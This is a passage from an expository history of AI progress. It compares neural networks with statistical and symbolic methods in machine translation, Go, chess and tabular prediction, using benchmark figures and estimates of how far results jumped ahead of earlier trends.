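At WMT, human judges rank anonymous translations, and the organisers treat systems as tied when the judgments do not separate them reliably. *Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) covers 68 systems from 24 institutions. The University of Montreal's neural system tied for first place from English to German with a statistical system from Edinburgh that used grammatical structure. In its four other language directions, it came between joint third and tenth, placing lowest in Finnish to English. In another contest that year on translating spoken talks, a neural system beat several phrase-based systems from English to German by 5.3 BLEU points.

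A year later the University of Edinburgh entered a neural system in eight of the twelve directions. According to WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), the system won four outright and tied for first in three. Edinburgh's own phrase-based system finished in the last group from English to German. The neural system lost only from English to Russian, where a system built on hand-written rules still won by a wide margin, as it had in 2015.

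The neural system's advantage was mainly that its sentences sounded more natural. Sennrich, who helped build it, compared it with an unnamed online service on translation from four languages into English. Judges rated its fluency 13% higher but its accuracy in preserving meaning only 1% higher, and its accuracy was lower from Romanian and Russian. It also had trouble with the German word *Schläger*, which can mean "racket" or "thug", and in one sentence described a man as attacked "by the racket".

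By 2017 most systems competing at WMT were neural. *Urdu-English Machine Transliteration using Neural Networks* (2020) states that WMT had one neural entry in 2015 and that all entries were neural in 2017. The 2017 claim is second-hand and may be too strong, but that year's conference programme lists many neural systems. SYSTRAN, an established translation company, built one of them with open-source software, as Deng, Kim and colleagues describe in *SYSTRAN Purely Neural MT Engines for WMT2017* (2017). *The University of Edinburgh's Neural MT Systems for WMT17* (2017) reports that Edinburgh tied for first in 11 of its 12 translation directions among entries trained only on the supplied data.

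If the 2015 tie counts as the first overtaking result in the contest, competitors took about two years to adopt neural methods, compared with one year at ImageNet. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) calls the change a "radical and sudden departure" from many earlier lines of research. That seems a fair description of what researchers worked on, but the scores rose less suddenly.

### How large was the jump?

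Edinburgh tested its systems from successive years on the same English-German sentences. The BLEU scores below come from Sennrich's slides, including Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*. The neural result for 2015 is Montreal's.

| Method | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | – |
| Statistical, with grammatical structure | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | – |
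| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

The best score rose from 20.3 to 22.0 in the two years before the neural system took the lead, or 0.85 points a year. It then rose by 2.7 points in one year, a jump that put it 2.2 years ahead of the earlier trend (2.7 / 0.85 − 1). The jump is smaller when compared with a longer series. On an older set of sentences, the best system of 2007 scored 14.6 and a 2014 system scored 23.6, a gain of about 1.3 points a year. At that rate, the jump was only 1.1 years.

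By 2015, phrase-based systems were no longer the best of the older methods, and extrapolating from them alone gives a very different answer. They gained a quarter of a point a year from 2013 to 2015, and the neural result arrived almost fifteen years ahead of that trend.

A jump of one or two years seems most likely, which is somewhat less than the estimates for ImageNet. The evidence comes mostly from one laboratory and one language pair, and BLEU is an imperfect measure. Montreal's score of 18.9 is hard to reconcile with its tie for first place in the same year, unless the score comes from a weaker version of its system.

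### Why translation came later

Translation required much larger networks than image recognition did. AlexNet's last layer chose among 1,000 categories, while Sutskever's decoder chose among 80,000 words at every step. Of his network's 384 million weights, only 64 million were in the recurrent layers, and the rest were in the tables that connected words to the network. Four of the eight graphics processors in his machine only calculated the probabilities of output words. Training took about ten days. At the speed he reports for a single processor, it would have taken more than a month.

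Even 80,000 words were not enough, because names and compound words are practically unlimited. The early networks replaced every unknown word with the same marker. In Sennrich's example, one Montreal system replaced "indoor temperature" with that marker, and another translated it into German as *Innenpool*, "indoor pool". His group split rare words into common fragments, so its network could build *Innentemperatur* from two parts. This raised the English-to-German score from 22.0 to 22.8, still below the statistical system's 24.4.

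The older systems also made better use of text that had no translation than the early networks did. WMT supplied 136 million German news sentences in 2015, but the German-English debates of the European Parliament came to only 1.9 million sentence pairs. A phrase-based system could train its language model on all the German text. Sennrich's group found a way for networks to use such text too, called back-translation. They translated German sentences into English by machine, then trained the network to translate this English back into the original German. Mistakes in the English did limited harm because the network was learning to produce the German, which people had written.

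| English-German system | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Statistical, with grammatical structure | 24.4 |
| Four neural networks, parallel texts only | 23.6 |
| Four neural networks, with back-translation | 26.5 |

The network trailed the statistical system until it had access to this text, which suggests that much of the delay came from how data was used rather than from the encoder-decoder itself.

Hybrid systems also helped the older method keep its lead. In 2014 Google's networks raised the phrase-based baseline by 3.2 points when they rescored its candidate translations, and the combination beat the networks alone. A team that wanted the best translations that year had good reason to keep its statistical system and add a network. The RWTH Aachen group was still doing this in 2015 (Peter, Toutounchi and colleagues, 2015). In speech recognition, by contrast, replacing one component had been enough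 to beat the old systems.

### Google replaces its own system

Wu and colleagues wrote that neural translation had been kept out of products because it was slow, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. Their system, GNMT, had eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder, connected by attention. They split words into fragments, as Sennrich's group had done, and added a penalty for translations that ignored some of the source words. Training on the public English-French data took 96 graphics processors about six days.

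To make the system fast enough for a live service, Google stored the weights in 8 bits and ran the system on Tensor Processing Units, chips it had designed for neural networks. The system translated 6,003 test sentences in 384 seconds on these chips, compared with 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors and 3,028 seconds on a graphics processor.

People fluent in both languages then rated 500 sentences in each direction from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The last two columns show how much of the gap GNMT closed between the old system's rating and the human translators' rating, and between the old system's rating and a perfect 6.

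| Direction | Phrase-based | GNMT | Human | Gap to human closed | Gap to 6 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 | 87% | 49% |
| English to French | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 | 64% | 34% |
| English to Chinese | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 | 58% | 28% |
| Spanish to English | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 | 63% | 28% |
| French to English | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 | 83% | 31% |
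| Chinese to English | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 | 60% | 25% |

Google summarised these results as a 60% reduction in translation errors, although the percentages measure how far the ratings moved towards those of human translators rather than counting errors. Human translators are a reasonable reference point, since even they averaged only about 5, but the reduction is about half as large when measured against a perfect score. The sentences were also fairly simple and came from news sites and Wikipedia without their context. Still, GNMT did better in all six directions, and it was compared with Google's own production system rather than a simplified baseline.

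In September 2016 Wu and colleagues described GNMT as a production system and wrote that they used the new chips to serve live traffic. Google had gone from its first encoder-decoder result to a product in about two years. Outside groups could not easily match its advantages, which included collections of translated text 100 to 1,000 times larger than WMT's. At Edinburgh, the researchers who knew statistical translation best also switched to neural systems. Sennrich had worked on the grammar-based system that tied for first in 2015, and his neural system beat it in 2016.

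## Go and chess: neural networks joined to symbolic search

In speech, vision and translation, neural networks overtook mostly statistical methods. The strongest Go and chess programs, by contrast, relied on search, a technique from symbolic AI in which a program uses the rules of the game to explore possible sequences of moves. Neural networks took over two jobs within this search, choosing which moves to explore and evaluating the resulting positions, but the search itself remained. In Go, a company from outside the field overtook all the existing programs by combining networks with search. In chess, the leading program added a network to the search it already used.

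### Searching a game tree

A game tree starts from the current position and has a branch for every legal move, then for every reply, and so on. A program that searches the tree assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply worst for the program. Suppose the two replies to move A lead to positions worth 1 and 0, and the two replies to move B lead to positions worth −2 and 5. Then A is worth 0 and B is worth −2, so the program plays A. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess, saves work by abandoning B as soon as it finds the reply worth −2, without evaluating the other.

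A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, which gives around 10¹²⁴ possible sequences. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives around 10³⁶⁰. No program can search all the sequences in either game. Chess programs search a limited number of moves ahead and score the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula based on the pieces left on the board and other features that experts chose. IBM's Deep Blue used this method to beat the world champion in 1997.

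Nobody had found a good evaluation function for Go, where all the stones are alike and the value of a group depends on whether it will survive much later in the game. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors did little to improve Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, although chess programs could use them to search deeper.

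### Monte Carlo tree search

The method that led computer Go after 2006 does not need an evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search estimates how good a position is by playing the game out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The program moves down the part of the tree it has already built, choosing at each position the move with the highest score on a formula.
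2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. It plays out the rest of the game quickly to see who wins.
4. It records the result for every move along the path.

The usual formula, known as UCT, is

w/n + c √(ln N / n)

where n is how often the program has tried the move, w is how many of those simulations it won, N is how often it has visited the position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves it has rarely tried. For example, suppose that c is 1 and that after 100 simulations move A has won 54 out of 90 and move B 5 out of 10. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the program tries B next, even though A has won more often. After thousands of simulations it plays the move it has tried most.

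Many processors can run simulations at the same time, so better hardware began to help again. Amateur Go players have grades called dan, and a difference of one grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player places at the start. According to *Computer Go*, the program Zen reached 5 dan on the Go server KGS in 2011. In 2012 and 2013, Zen and its rival Crazy Stone each beat a top-ranked professional with a four-stone handicap. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost a match without a handicap to a 6-dan amateur, although it won the first game.

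### Networks that predicted expert moves

Two groups reported in December 2014 that convolutional networks, like those that recognise photographs, could predict the moves of strong Go players. A Go board suits such a network because it is a 19 by 19 grid and the same local patterns occur all over it. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, predicted up to 44.4% of expert moves. Their network beat GNU Go, an older program, and won a few games against a stronger program that used Monte Carlo search. They wrote that the "most obvious next step" was to let a network suggest moves to a Monte Carlo program.

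In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network that predicted expert moves with 55% accuracy. Without looking ahead, it beat GNU Go in 97% of games and played about as well as a Monte Carlo program that simulated two million positions per move. The group included Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet. Two other members, Aja Huang and David Silver, worked at DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought that year, and later led the work on AlphaGo.

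### How AlphaGo used its networks

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they trained AlphaGo in stages:

1. They trained a 13-layer policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It gave every legal move a probability, and its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors.
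2. They let a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted its weights to make the moves of the winning side more likely. After a day it won more than 80% of its games against the original.
3. They used the improved copy to play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. From these they trained a value network, which predicts the winner from the position alone.

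The value network's training positions each had to come from a separate game, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. When the group trained the network on complete human games, it memorised the results, and its error was 0.37 on new positions compared with 0.19 on those it had seen. When they trained it on self-play positions, each from a separate game, the errors were almost equal, at 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on the training positions.

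During a game, AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search with two changes. At each position it chose the move with the highest value of

Q + c P √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far and P is the probability from the policy network. UCT gives an untried move an infinite bonus, so in its basic form it has to try all 250 moves before it tries any of them twice. In AlphaGo, if c is 1 and N is 100, an untried move with a probability of 40% has a bonus of 4, and one with a probability of 0.1% has a bonus of 0.01. The search therefore spends almost all its time on a few plausible moves.

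The other change was to how it scored new positions:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

Here v is the value network's estimate, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win; z is the result of one quick playout; and λ was 0.5. If the network gives a position 0.4 and the playout ends in a loss, the score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

AlphaGo still depended on its search. In tests by Silver's group, its best policy network, playing without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Monte Carlo program. The complete AlphaGo won all or nearly all of its games against Pachi. The search worked best when it scored positions with both the value network and playouts. This version won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two, though even the version without playouts was stronger than every other Go program. Within the search, the policy network trained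 only on human moves worked better than its improved copy, probably because people choose a more varied set of promising moves.

AlphaGo's playouts also used some handwritten knowledge of Go, in the form of small patterns and a few common-sense rules, though less than other programs had. AlphaGo was therefore as much a merger of the two traditions as a victory for neural networks. The rules of the game and the tree search came from symbolic AI, while the networks provided most of the evaluation of moves and positions.

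### AlphaGo's results and its hardware

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on one machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. A version running on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none in October 2015. It also won three of five informal games against him with less time per move. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

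In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the Lee match, Brundage argued that hardware accounted for much of this lead. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Adding more processors took the same program from amateur to professional level. He knew of no earlier Go program that had used nearly as much hardware, and no one had tested Crazy Stone or Zen on a similar cluster, so the size of AlphaGo's lead on equal hardware is unknown.

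Other groups were already combining networks with search. One or two researchers at Facebook had built a program that gained two or three grades in a few months and reached 5 dan. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly because it had added neural networks. The record for predicting moves had also risen less abruptly than it first appears. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) compared its 57% with a previous record of 44%, but more than a year earlier Maddison's group, which shared several members with AlphaGo's, had reported 55%.

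### How far ahead of the trend?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the size of the jump in an online discussion in September 2021. The question mattered to them because Yudkowsky thinks AI may later improve very suddenly, while Christiano expects more continuous progress.

Christiano first measured progress in handicap stones, and by this measure the first AlphaGo, which beat Fan Hui, was roughly on trend. He estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and that the best programs of 2012 played at 4 to 5 dan. AlphaGo was 4 or 5 stones stronger about four years later, and he attributed one of those stones to extra compute during play.

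But DeepMind kept improving the program. AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. That October, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, described AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself and was stronger still. Christiano estimated that these later systems were 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend, with about 3 stones due to compute, and suggested calling this six years ahead of schedule.

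He then raised his estimate after using Elo ratings, where a 230-point lead means winning 79% of games and equals about one stone. If progress had been 200 points a year and the final system was 3,200 points above the best of 2012, it had made 16 years of progress in five, which put it 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and noted that self-play ratings exaggerate differences at the top. These adjustments suggested a lead of seven to nine years, but in a later note his best guess was "probably 10 years ahead".

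The same assumptions give an estimate for each version of AlphaGo. The ratings below come from DeepMind (2017), except the last, which is from *Truth from Zero* (2017). The baseline is Crazy Stone's rating of 1,900, taken as the level of 2012.

| Version | Year | Elo rating | Years of earlier progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat Fan Hui | 2015 | 3,100 | 6 | 3 |
| Beat Lee Sedol | 2016 | 3,700 | 9 | 5 |
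| AlphaGo Master | 2017 | 4,800 | 14.5 | 9.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 5,185 | 16.4 | 11.4 |

None of these figures is adjusted for hardware. Most of the lead developed during about two years of work on one program after the match against Fan Hui.

Yudkowsky distrusted the calculation in stones. He suspected that someone could pick a measure in hindsight that made AlphaGo seem predictable, and he called the rise from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional "a HELL of a leap for 4 years". Christiano replied that he was using stones only as a unit of Elo, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky also wondered whether programs had earned the 5-dan rating under special conditions, such as short time limits. This doubt has some support, since Zen reached 5 dan in games with 15 seconds per move, which probably favours a computer. If the programs of 2012 were weaker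 than their rank, AlphaGo's jump was larger.

His main argument was about foresight. He did not recall AI researchers announcing a year beforehand that they were about to beat the best players. Skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, and he had not disagreed. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his related argument that AlphaGo added very little new technology yet broke the trend in playing strength. Knowing the techniques available in 2014 would therefore have given little idea of how well a program could soon play.

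Forecasts of the breakthrough varied in accuracy. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade. But Brundage reports that in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing programs, said in 2015 that it would take five years at most. Progress had slowed after Yamashita's forecast, so a new extrapolation in 2014 would probably have given a later date.

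Christiano attributed much of the surprise to "extremely little investment in playing better go". DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on a problem that others had worked on in very small teams, and used far more hardware. He argued that large jumps tend to happen in such neglected areas and become rarer as an area attracts more money. This seems a good explanation of why a jump was possible in Go, but no one could have used it to predict when one would happen. Yudkowsky made a similar point when he said that he would have had to bet on a whole portfolio of trends to bet on his view in 2015.

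By the end, the two disagreed more about what the jump implied than about its size. A ten-year lead would reach AI Impacts' threshold for a large discontinuity and is well above the most plausible estimates for speech, images and translation. But that figure describes the systems of 2017, and the program that first beat a professional was probably no more than three years ahead.

### Chess: the incumbent adopts the network

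Chess offers a rough test of Christiano's explanation, because programmers had worked intensively on the game for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds only one notable jump in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018, a gain in 2008 equal to four years of progress at the earlier rate.

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and used its network to guide a tree search. In 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none, for a score of 64%, or a lead of about 100 Elo points. The Stockfish team reported with version 14 that their program had gained about 80 points a year between 2016 and 2021, so AlphaZero's lead was worth little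 more than a year of Stockfish's progress.

The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, kept alpha-beta search instead of copying AlphaZero's design, and on 6 August 2020 they added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The network, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, so the network runs fast on ordinary processors. Roughly speaking, when a knight moves, the program subtracts the weights for a knight on the old square and adds those for the new one, instead of recalculating the whole first layer.

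The developers trained the network on the evaluations of millions of positions that a program had searched to a moderate depth. According to Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, Stockfish with the network examined about half as many positions per second but judged them better. In 60,000 test games, it performed 93 Elo points better than the version with the hand-written evaluation, again about a year of normal progress.

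These small jumps fit Christiano's view that heavy investment makes progress smoother. But chess also differs from Go in other ways. Its hand-written evaluations already worked well, so a network had less to add. And when most games between the best programs end in draws, even a much better player may gain few points. So the comparison can't show how much of the difference investment caused.

Stockfish added a network less than three years after AlphaZero, but gave up its old evaluation gradually. Later in August 2020 the developers began using the network for positions where the two sides had similar material and the hand-written formula for the rest, which gained about 20 more points, as *Stockfish NNUE* describes. By the summer of 2023 the formula made up about a quarter of the code but added only about 2 points, according to *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by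 Joost VandeVondele* (2023). The developers then deleted it, about three years after adding the network. Version 16.1, in 2024, was the first release without it.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, became Stockfish's main rival and helped improve it. Stockfish's developers trained version 14 partly on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and they used a Leela network to rescore all the training positions for version 19, released in 2026. They report that version 19 still consistently finishes first in engine championships. In chess, the established program thus kept its lead by adopting the part of the new method that worked best with its own search.

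## Tabular data: a field where older methods held their lead

Neural networks won in speech, images, translation and Go, so a history limited to those fields would make the outcome look inevitable. Tabular data is the main counterexample. Banks and hospitals keep much of their data in tables, with one row per customer or patient, and often want to predict one column from the others, such as whether a borrower will default. For about a decade after AlexNet, the best method for this was usually a sum of many small decision trees. Neural networks took a clear lead on small tables only around 2025, and may still not have one on the largest.

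### How boosted trees work

A decision tree predicts a value through a series of yes-or-no tests on single columns, such as whether a flat is larger than 50 square metres. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another and fits each new tree to the remaining errors. Suppose a program must predict the rents of four flats, starting from their average rent of 800 and using only one test per tree.

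| Flat | Area | Lift | Rent | Error at the start | Error after tree 1 | Error after tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m² | No | 500 | −300 | −100 | 0 |
| B | 35 m² | Yes | 700 | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| C | 70 m² | No | 900 | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| D | 80 m² | Yes | 1,100 | +300 | +100 | 0 |

1. The program tries every possible test and keeps the one that leaves the smallest squared errors, which here is whether the area is above 50 m². The errors average −200 for the small flats and +200 for the large ones. The first tree outputs these averages, so the predictions become 600 and 1,000.
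2. The second tree fits the errors that are left. The best test is now whether the building has a lift, and the tree outputs −100 without one and +100 with one.
3. The program adds everything up. For flat A, 800 − 200 − 100 = 500, which is correct.

Real programs use hundreds of trees and add only a fraction of each one, which makes them less likely to memorise the training rows:

Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η hₘ(x)

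Here Fₘ is the prediction after m trees, hₘ is the newest tree and η is a small number such as 0.1. The "gradient" is the slope of the error with respect to the prediction. For half the squared error, the slope with its sign reversed is the remaining error. For other measures of error, the trees fit this reversed slope instead of the remaining error. A random forest, an older method, trains its trees separately on random samples of the data and averages their predictions.

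Tests on single columns suit tables well. According to *TabFM* (2026), they reliably handle mixed column types, missing entries and uneven scales. For example, converting the areas above to square feet would change the threshold but none of the predictions.

### An early win for networks

In 2012, the year of AlexNet, neural networks also won a contest on tabular data. The drug company Merck sponsored it on Kaggle, a website for prediction contests. Teams used many numerical descriptions of each molecule's structure to predict how strongly it would act on 15 biological targets. George Dahl's team came first with networks trained with dropout, according to *Dropout*, the NIPS abstract of a talk by Dahl. The networks beat a random forest, according to slides by Ma, a Merck scientist.

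Sepp Hochreiter, who had described the vanishing gradient, thought the win showed the promise of deep networks for drug design, but called the contest's dataset unrealistically small. The dataset was also unusual for a table because every column described chemical structure, whereas a bank's table might mix age, income and postcode.

The win did not lead most people who work with tables to switch. Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin had developed a boosted-tree program called XGBoost. *XGBoost* (2016) reported that 17 of the 29 winning solutions published on Kaggle's blog in 2015 used the program. Eight of those 17 used no other model, and most of the others combined it with neural networks. Every top-ten team in that year's KDD Cup, another contest, also used it. Chen and Guestrin had an interest in citing these figures, and not all the Kaggle contests involved tables. Still, competitors were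 free to use any method and had good reason to choose the most accurate.

### Why trees did better

Researchers kept designing neural networks for tables, and most of their papers claimed to match or beat trees. But Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux pointed out in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) that most of these networks seemed to fail on new datasets. Tabular data had no standard benchmark like ImageNet, so each group could choose its own test and tune its own method more carefully than the methods it was compared with.

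Grinsztajn and colleagues therefore assembled 45 datasets, nearly all with at least 3,000 rows, and limited the training data to 10,000 rows in their main comparison. They left out images, time series and tasks on which a simple linear model did almost as well as the complex ones. They compared three tree methods with four neural networks, trying about 400 random combinations of settings, such as the number of layers, for each method on each dataset. Trees scored better on average however many of these combinations the researchers considered, and generally took less time per run. The gap narrowed somewhat when the tables contained only numbers, but most of it remained.

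To find out why, the group altered the datasets and measured how the gap changed. They first smoothed the training labels, so that rows with similar values received similar labels. Slight smoothing clearly reduced the accuracy of trees but hardly affected the networks. This suggests that the true patterns were irregular, with sudden jumps, and that the networks had not been learning the fine detail.

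They also measured the effect of uninformative columns. Boosted trees lost little accuracy when the least useful half of the columns was deleted, which means many of the columns contributed almost nothing. Deleting them narrowed the gap between trees and the simpler networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it. A tree can ignore a useless column by never testing it, whereas a network starts with weights on every column and has to learn to cancel the effect of the useless ones.

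In the third experiment, the group rotated the data, which replaces the columns with mixtures of them. For example, age and weight might become 0.8 × age + 0.6 × weight and 0.8 × weight − 0.6 × age. This loses no information, but a tree can no longer check whether someone is over 60 by testing one column. The simplest networks did as well on the rotated data as on the original, since their first layer mixes the columns anyway. The trees lost so much accuracy that all the networks beat them. Much of the trees' advantage therefore seems to have come from people having chosen columns that are meaningful on their own.

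These three experiments covered only classification from numerical columns, and the group presented them as a partial explanation.

### A network trained on artificial tables

A vision group with few labelled pictures could reuse a network trained on ImageNet. This is harder with tables, because the third column might hold blood pressure in one and a price in another. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, instead trained a network, TabPFN, to perform the general task of learning from a table:

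1. They generated about 100 million artificial tables. For each one, a program drew a random diagram of causes and effects, passed random numbers through it, and took some of the resulting quantities as columns. Small neural networks computed some of the effects, and decision trees computed others.
2. They hid part of one column in every table and trained the network to fill it in. This took eight graphics processors two weeks.
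3. To use the network on a real table, they give it the labelled rows together with the rows to predict. It produces all the predictions in one pass, without changing its weights.

People call a network of this kind a tabular foundation model. Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores so that the best result on each dataset counted as 1 and the worst as 0. On the 29 classification datasets, TabPFN averaged 0.939 in 2.8 seconds without tuning, while CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, averaged 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. Because of the rescaling, these averages are a poor guide to how much more accurate TabPFN was in absolute terms. But it also beat the trees on the 2022 benchmark, and useless columns hardly affected it.

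Hollmann and colleagues still recommended programs such as CatBoost for larger tables and for very irregular numerical targets. TabPFN was also slow at single predictions. With 10,000 training rows and 10 columns, each took 0.2 seconds, a thousand times as long as with CatBoost. That delay could matter to a bank that has to check card payments as they happen.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of 16 methods in *TabArena*. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined, rejecting many because they were duplicates, set unrealistic tasks or weren't really tables. Only 12 datasets from the 2022 benchmark met their criteria. CatBoost came first when each method used its best single combination of settings. When the team averaged models with different settings, ordinary networks trained on one table at a time did best overall, though a boosted-tree program was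 also in the top three. On the 33 datasets within TabPFN's limits, TabPFN won by a large margin. Some of the team had helped to build TabPFN or other networks in the comparison, but the team published its code and results.

### Where trees still lead

Newer foundation models can handle larger tables. Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, claims in its report *TabPFN-3* (2026) that the new version beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns. The claim rests mainly on 13 datasets that the company selected. Prior Labs concedes that the design can become a bottleneck when a table has both very many rows and very many columns.

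*Beyond IID* (2026), whose contributors include Prior Labs staff, compares 11 methods on 142 datasets and is less favourable to foundation models. These models matched or beat the other methods on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but trees and ordinary networks did better on larger tables and on grouped data, where a program has to make predictions for a group, such as a hospital, that contributed no training rows. The result for large tables is weaker than it looks, because the study did not include TabPFN-3 and two of its three foundation models did not run on tables of more than 100,000 rows, so the researchers gave them the scores of an untuned random forest.

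The advantage of foundation models seems to shrink as tables grow. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders lose. The two exceptions had 307,511 and 58,862 rows, which were large for that study.

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, tested even larger tables. They trained models for eight tasks on 10,000 to about 10 million rows and usually tested them on later data. Trees and ordinary networks improved at broadly similar rates as the data grew. Some foundation models kept improving up to about a million rows, but others stopped improving or got worse on three tasks.

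| Training rows | Likely position in 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | Foundation models lead | Hollmann and colleagues; Erickson and colleagues |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Foundation models level or ahead, except on grouped data | *Beyond IID* |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Disputed between foundation models and the older methods | Prior Labs; *Beyond IID* |
| Above 1 million | Trees and ordinary networks improve at similar rates | Rubachev and colleagues |

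These are averages, and the best method for a particular table may differ. *OmniTabBench* (2026) finds that no family of methods wins on all of its 3,030 datasets. Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that foundation models won about 83% of 189 classification tasks, with trees and ordinary networks winning the rest.

People have switched to neural networks more slowly than one might expect from the benchmarks. *TabFM*, published in September 2026, still describes tree ensembles as the main method for tables. Erickson and colleagues thought the most common reason for choosing trees over deep learning was that neural network software was less well written and maintained. Prior Labs can convert TabPFN-3 into a set of trees for a particular dataset, for customers who need very fast predictions or whose regulators require a familiar type of model.

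### Solvers and proof checkers

Some symbolic programs have survived because their users need certainty. A satisfiability solver takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. For example, no values satisfy "A or B", "not A or B" and "not B" together, because B must be false, and the first two conditions then require A to be both true and false. Engineers use these solvers to check that two circuit designs give the same output for every input. A neural network that was right 99.9% of the time would not be reliable enough to replace a solver, although it might help one choose which values to try first.

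Proof checkers such as Lean accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. They are useful for mathematics written by AI, which may be convincing but subtly wrong. A neural network proposes the proof and the checker tests it, somewhat as networks propose moves and search tests them in Go. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

### What separated the fields that switched

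A shortage of data does not fully explain why deep learning failed to overtake older methods on tables. Microsoft's speech network beat the older recogniser after training on only 24 hours of recordings, whereas tree-based models match ordinary networks on tables of up to 10 million rows.

The quality of the features people had already found seems to matter more. In speech and vision, networks gained by learning better features than the hand-designed ones, but the columns of a table are usually informative features already. Most tables also lack anything like the arrangement of pixels that convolutional networks exploit. Even on handwritten digits, the pretrained network of 2006 barely beat the SVM when neither could use that arrangement.

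Boosted trees were also stronger incumbents than the older methods in vision. They trained quickly on ordinary processors and kept improving, with papers on two new programs, LightGBM and CatBoost, in 2017 and 2018, whereas the older object detectors had stalled before R-CNN.

Pretraining finally changed the ranking on small tables by letting a network apply what it had learned from other tables to a new one. Grinsztajn and colleagues had explained why networks trained on a single table did worse than tree-based models, but much of that explanation did not apply to a network pretrained on 100 million other tables.

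## Could kernel methods have kept up with more compute?

Boosted trees stayed competitive on tabular data throughout the 2010s, while SVMs faded quickly in speech and vision. A common explanation is that kernel methods need too much computation as datasets grow. If that were the whole reason, faster computers or better approximations could have kept kernel methods level with neural networks. Researchers have since built very large kernel machines, so part of this explanation can be tested.

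### The cost of comparing every pair

Many recent experiments use kernel regression, a close relative of the SVM. Its prediction for a new input x is

f(x) = k(x, X) (K + λI)⁻¹ y

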